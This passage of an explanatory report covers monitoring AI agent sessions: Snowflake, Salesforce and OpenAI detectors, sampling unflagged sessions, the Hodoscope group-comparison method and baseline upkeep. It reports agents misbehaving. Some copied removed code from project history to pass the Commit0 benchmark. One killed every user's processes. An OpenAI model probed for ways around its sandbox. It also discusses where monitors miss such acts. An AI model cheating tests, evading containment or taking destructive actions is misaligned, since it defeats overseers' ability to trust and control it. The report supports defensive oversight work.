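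Snowflake's system has two stages, but the first uses a lightweight model to judge whether a session looks dangerous instead of measuring how far it departs from a statistical baseline. In a separate trial, Snowflake ran the system on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, and it flagged three people. One alert was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping.

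Another trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack Snowflake's own systems. The detector found risky activity by every one of them, but raised no alerts after accounting for what they were authorised to do. This kind of context reduces false alerts, but the detector could also fail to flag a tester who exceeded the agreed scope, unless the record of that scope is precise.

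As a check, Snowflake had three reasoning models review every session, including those the detector had judged harmless, and sent disagreements to people. This review comes closest to a search for missed dangers, but Snowflake doesn't report how many it found. If all three models overlook the same danger, they agree, so no person reviews the session. Snowflake also cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models. Accuracy means little for rare events, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the company's log.

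Salesforce's system is the closest to the detectors described in earlier sections. It compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, using measures such as the number of database calls, the share of the data accessed and how rarely agents use the fields involved. It doesn't read the prompts, because they are customers' data. The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries but dropped the score because the agents write the queries, so it mostly reflected how each agent was built. A language model explains the alerts in plain English. The team chose a simple distance-based score over a potentially more accurate one so that these explanations would be faithful.

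The low alert count, fewer than 30 from 1.8 million prompts, doesn't show that the detector is accurate, because raising the threshold can make the count as low as desired, and the summary describes tuning the detector to a desired volume. If the company flagged its sessions at the same rate, it would get one or two alerts a month and miss at least eight of its ten dangerous sessions.

The company's alerts also arrive 12 to 24 hours after the session, and investigating them adds to the delay. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, in which just over half of respondents said they typically needed at least four hours after detecting a behavioural anomaly to finish the investigation and repair. The company's agents complete about 550 sessions in four hours, so a review is more likely to prevent a repetition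 than to stop the original action.

OpenAI's monitor follows the whole session and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, whether or not the behaviour is unusual. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is much faster than sending alerts to a security team, but it offers little protection when the user is directing the misuse.

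OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way again. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

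### Reading sessions that nobody flagged

Reviewers can estimate misses directly by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose they read ten a day, or 300 a month. If eight of the ten dangerous sessions were flagged, two remain among about 99,000 unflagged ones, and the sample has only a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them.

If all 300 are harmless, the upper limit on the share of dangerous sessions is 1% by the rule of three, or about 990 missed sessions a month. Recall could then be anywhere from 0.8% (8 ÷ 998) to 100%.

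The sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a large failure. If a faulty update made 500 sessions a month dangerous without changing their scores, the 300 sampled sessions would include at least one of them about 78% of the time. The company can learn more about rare dangers by sampling from the kinds of session where a miss would do serious harm. If 2,000 unflagged sessions sent customer data to outside addresses and a random 300 of them were all harmless, the upper limit on missed dangerous sessions of that kind would be about 20.

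Reviewers should read these unflagged sessions mixed in with flagged ones, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may read the unflagged ones less carefully. Planting a few dangerous sessions in the mix would show how often reviewers miss one.

### Comparing groups of agents

Reviewers who read at random spend most of their time on routine work. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) directs them to behaviour that is more common in one group of agents than in others, for example in one language model among several that did the same tasks, so nobody has to say in advance what misbehaviour looks like.

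1. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose in about 20 words, leaving out details such as file and project names.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, and a program places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together.
3. The program estimates how densely each group's actions cover every point on the map and compares the groups.
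4. A person reads examples from the areas where one group stands out and decides whether the behaviour is acceptable.

The comparison for group g at point p is:

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

The program can also rank the actions for review. It scores each action by multiplying a weight that rises with Δ by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, so that reviewers don't keep reading the same behaviour.

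The team used the method to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to rewrite it. The map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 read projects' saved history far more often than other models did. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent was copying it. The team told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and remeasured the scores.

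| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All of these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, four of the models lost two tasks each, which could partly be chance, and MiniMax-M2.5 lost five. MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, as you would expect from an agent that now had to write the code.

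Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In the SWE-bench runs, an agent could find future fixes in a project's history. The team ran HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, with the best settings for each test.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
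|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Finding the misbehaviour took 6 to 23 times fewer readings with Hodoscope than in random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where results without the comparison varied widely. On the other two tests, reading the most crowded parts of the map first worked almost as well. The team also counted only actions from the group that contained the misbehaviour, whereas a company wouldn't know which group to check.

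Misbehaviour was also much more common in these tests than in the company's log. It made up 1.1% of actions in the ImpossibleBench group, over 100 times the share of dangerous sessions in the company's example. Zhong and colleagues caution that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison works less well when every group misbehaves equally often. The company's ten dangerous sessions would probably not form a visible cluster unless they resembled one another. The method is suited to detecting a new behaviour that appears across many sessions, perhaps after a change of model.

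A report of the issue can also help when the reviewer is a language model. The team showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent read a project's history to get the answer, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the team gave it a report of the issue. Without such a hint, a language model in the second stage could dismiss a session that a statistical pass had correctly flagged.

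But adding examples to a monitor's instructions doesn't always help. The team gave four language models six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope. On ImpossibleBench, the AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for GPT-5.4-nano and fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it miss other kinds of cheating. The company should test every change to a reader's instructions on old cases before using it.

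### What a reviewer records

A verdict is useful later only if someone can tell what it was based on. Snowflake's reviewers can confirm a detection, mark activity as authorised or ask for more context. They must give a reason each time, and later entries can't overwrite earlier ones. When a model fails or returns an unreadable answer, Snowflake records a visible failure instead of counting the session as harmless.

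The company could record session A as follows.

| Field | Entry for session A |
|---|---|
| Score and baseline | 14.4 nats, support baseline for June |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tools in use at the time |
| Verdict | Dangerous |
| Authority | The ticket concerned one household, and nobody had approved a wider search |
| Effect | 63 customer records read, none sent outside |
| Reason | The agent searched by postcode after it had found the right account |
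| Use in the baseline | Never |
| Use in tests | Yes, with customer details removed |

Each alert record should have one field for the reviewer's verdict and another for whether the session can be added to the baseline. For example, an export of 40,000 records might be harmless because it was part of an approved database move, but the company wouldn't want exports that large to look normal next month. An unresolved session should stay out of the baseline until someone reaches a verdict.

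### When new work joins the baseline

Frequency can't decide whether a new pattern is legitimate, since the Friday mail was frequent too. Somebody with authority over the work has to confirm it. The company could use this procedure for each update:

1. Keep every new session out of the baseline for a month, and keep flagged sessions out until they have a verdict.
2. Group the authorised alerts that resemble one another, and ask the person responsible for the work whether it will continue and within what limits.
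3. Read a random sample from each group, because one authorised session doesn't show that the others were.
4. Give one-off work, such as the database move, a temporary exception with an end date.
5. Add continuing work as a separate mode, tied to its own task in the ticketing system.
6. Run the planted and past dangerous sessions against the new baseline, and reject it if their scores have dropped too far.
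7. Keep the old baseline so that the company can return to it.

The task label in step 5 matters because a new mode can make a dangerous session look normal. Suppose the company starts a service that checks groups of linked accounts, with 2,000 sessions a month. These sessions typically read 60 records each, and the standard deviation of the record count on the log scale is 0.1. If the company adds this mode to one mixture for all its work, the surprisal of session A drops from 14.7 to about 2.6, below that of a typical audit. With a separate baseline for the new work, session A is still compared with other support sessions and has a surprisal of 14.4.

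Google is developing a similar check for rules. It plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, according to Help Net Security.

Leaving out every flagged session creates another problem. Suppose the company sets its threshold each month so that 1% of the previous month's baseline sessions exceed it, and drops all flagged sessions from the next baseline. In the first month, it flags 1% of sessions. The next baseline lacks those extremes, so the new threshold is lower and flags about 2%. If behaviour never changes, the share flagged in month n is:

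1 − 0.99ⁿ

By the twelfth month, the rate is 11.4%, or about 11,400 alerts. To prevent this, the company has to put authorised sessions back into the baseline. If reviewers can open only a random 100 of 1,000 flagged sessions, each session they clear can count as ten in the baseline.

### A new model or tool

A change to the agent can make much of its normal behaviour look strange at once, as the trip planner's new weather tool did. Salesforce expects extra noise for about a new agent's first 14 days. According to ai-era.pages.dev, Salesforce's speakers advised marking alerts from this period so that analysts don't lose trust in the detector.

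A warm-up is also risky because an agent that exceeds its authority from the first day can teach the detector that this is normal. OpenAI's long-running model illustrates this risk. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Existing tests hadn't caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

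The company could route 5% of its sessions to a new model for two weeks, or about 2,300 sessions, including about 470 exports. The old model would keep its own baseline. Reviewers could then compare the two groups, as Hodoscope does, and read the actions that only the new model takes. During these weeks, the company should rely more on fixed rules, such as a limit on records per ticket and approval for every deletion.

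Adding a tool takes less preparation if the agent and its tasks stay the same. Someone should label the tool by what it can read, change or send before the agent first uses it, so that the detector doesn't depend on an unfamiliar name. The company can then require approval for the tool's riskier uses until it has enough examples.

Many organisations seem to find it difficult to set and maintain baselines for AI agents. In Abnormal AI's survey, nearly half of respondents rated their organisations as not at all effective at this, although about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. These are opinions rather than measurements, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject.

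### Fast and slow updates

The sooner a baseline updates, the sooner legitimate changes stop causing false alerts. If a new kind of authorised work produces 20 alerts a day, those alerts can take up a reviewer's entire daily capacity, and a detector that waits a month to update would send 600. Salesforce rebuilds its baselines every night, which makes sense when customers constantly change some 12,000 active agents.

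But a fast baseline also follows harmful changes. Suppose the support agent reads 1% more records each day. After a year, it would read about 190 records for a typical ticket instead of five. A baseline built from the last 30 days would lag by about a third of a standard deviation, so an ordinary session would never look unusual. The year's increase is 7.9 standard deviations when measured against the original baseline. A CUSUM chart with a fixed mean would raise an alarm within about ten days. A fast baseline is also more vulnerable to masking.

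The company can update the baseline at two speeds. It can add its own changes, such as a new service or a database move, as soon as the responsible person has approved them. Changes that it only observes should wait for the monthly update and a review. This delays legitimate changes that nobody announced, but reviewers most need to see those changes.

How long to keep old data depends on how rarely some normal work happens. A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security that an authorised user might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. With a 90-day baseline, that person's return would look suspicious. Year-end work raises the same problem, so the company needs at least 13 months of history to compare one December with the last.

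The company could keep each session's feature vector for 13 months and delete most of the full records after three, which would still have covered the delay of almost two months in the Medicare case. With 12 features per session, the vectors for 1.3 million sessions contain 15.6 million numbers, or about 125 megabytes. The company can keep reviewed dangerous sessions longer as tests, without the customers' details. It should store each vector with the session's identifier and the versions of the model and tools. If an investigation later finds that a session was dangerous, the company can remove its vector and rebuild the baseline, which it couldn't do from a running average alone.
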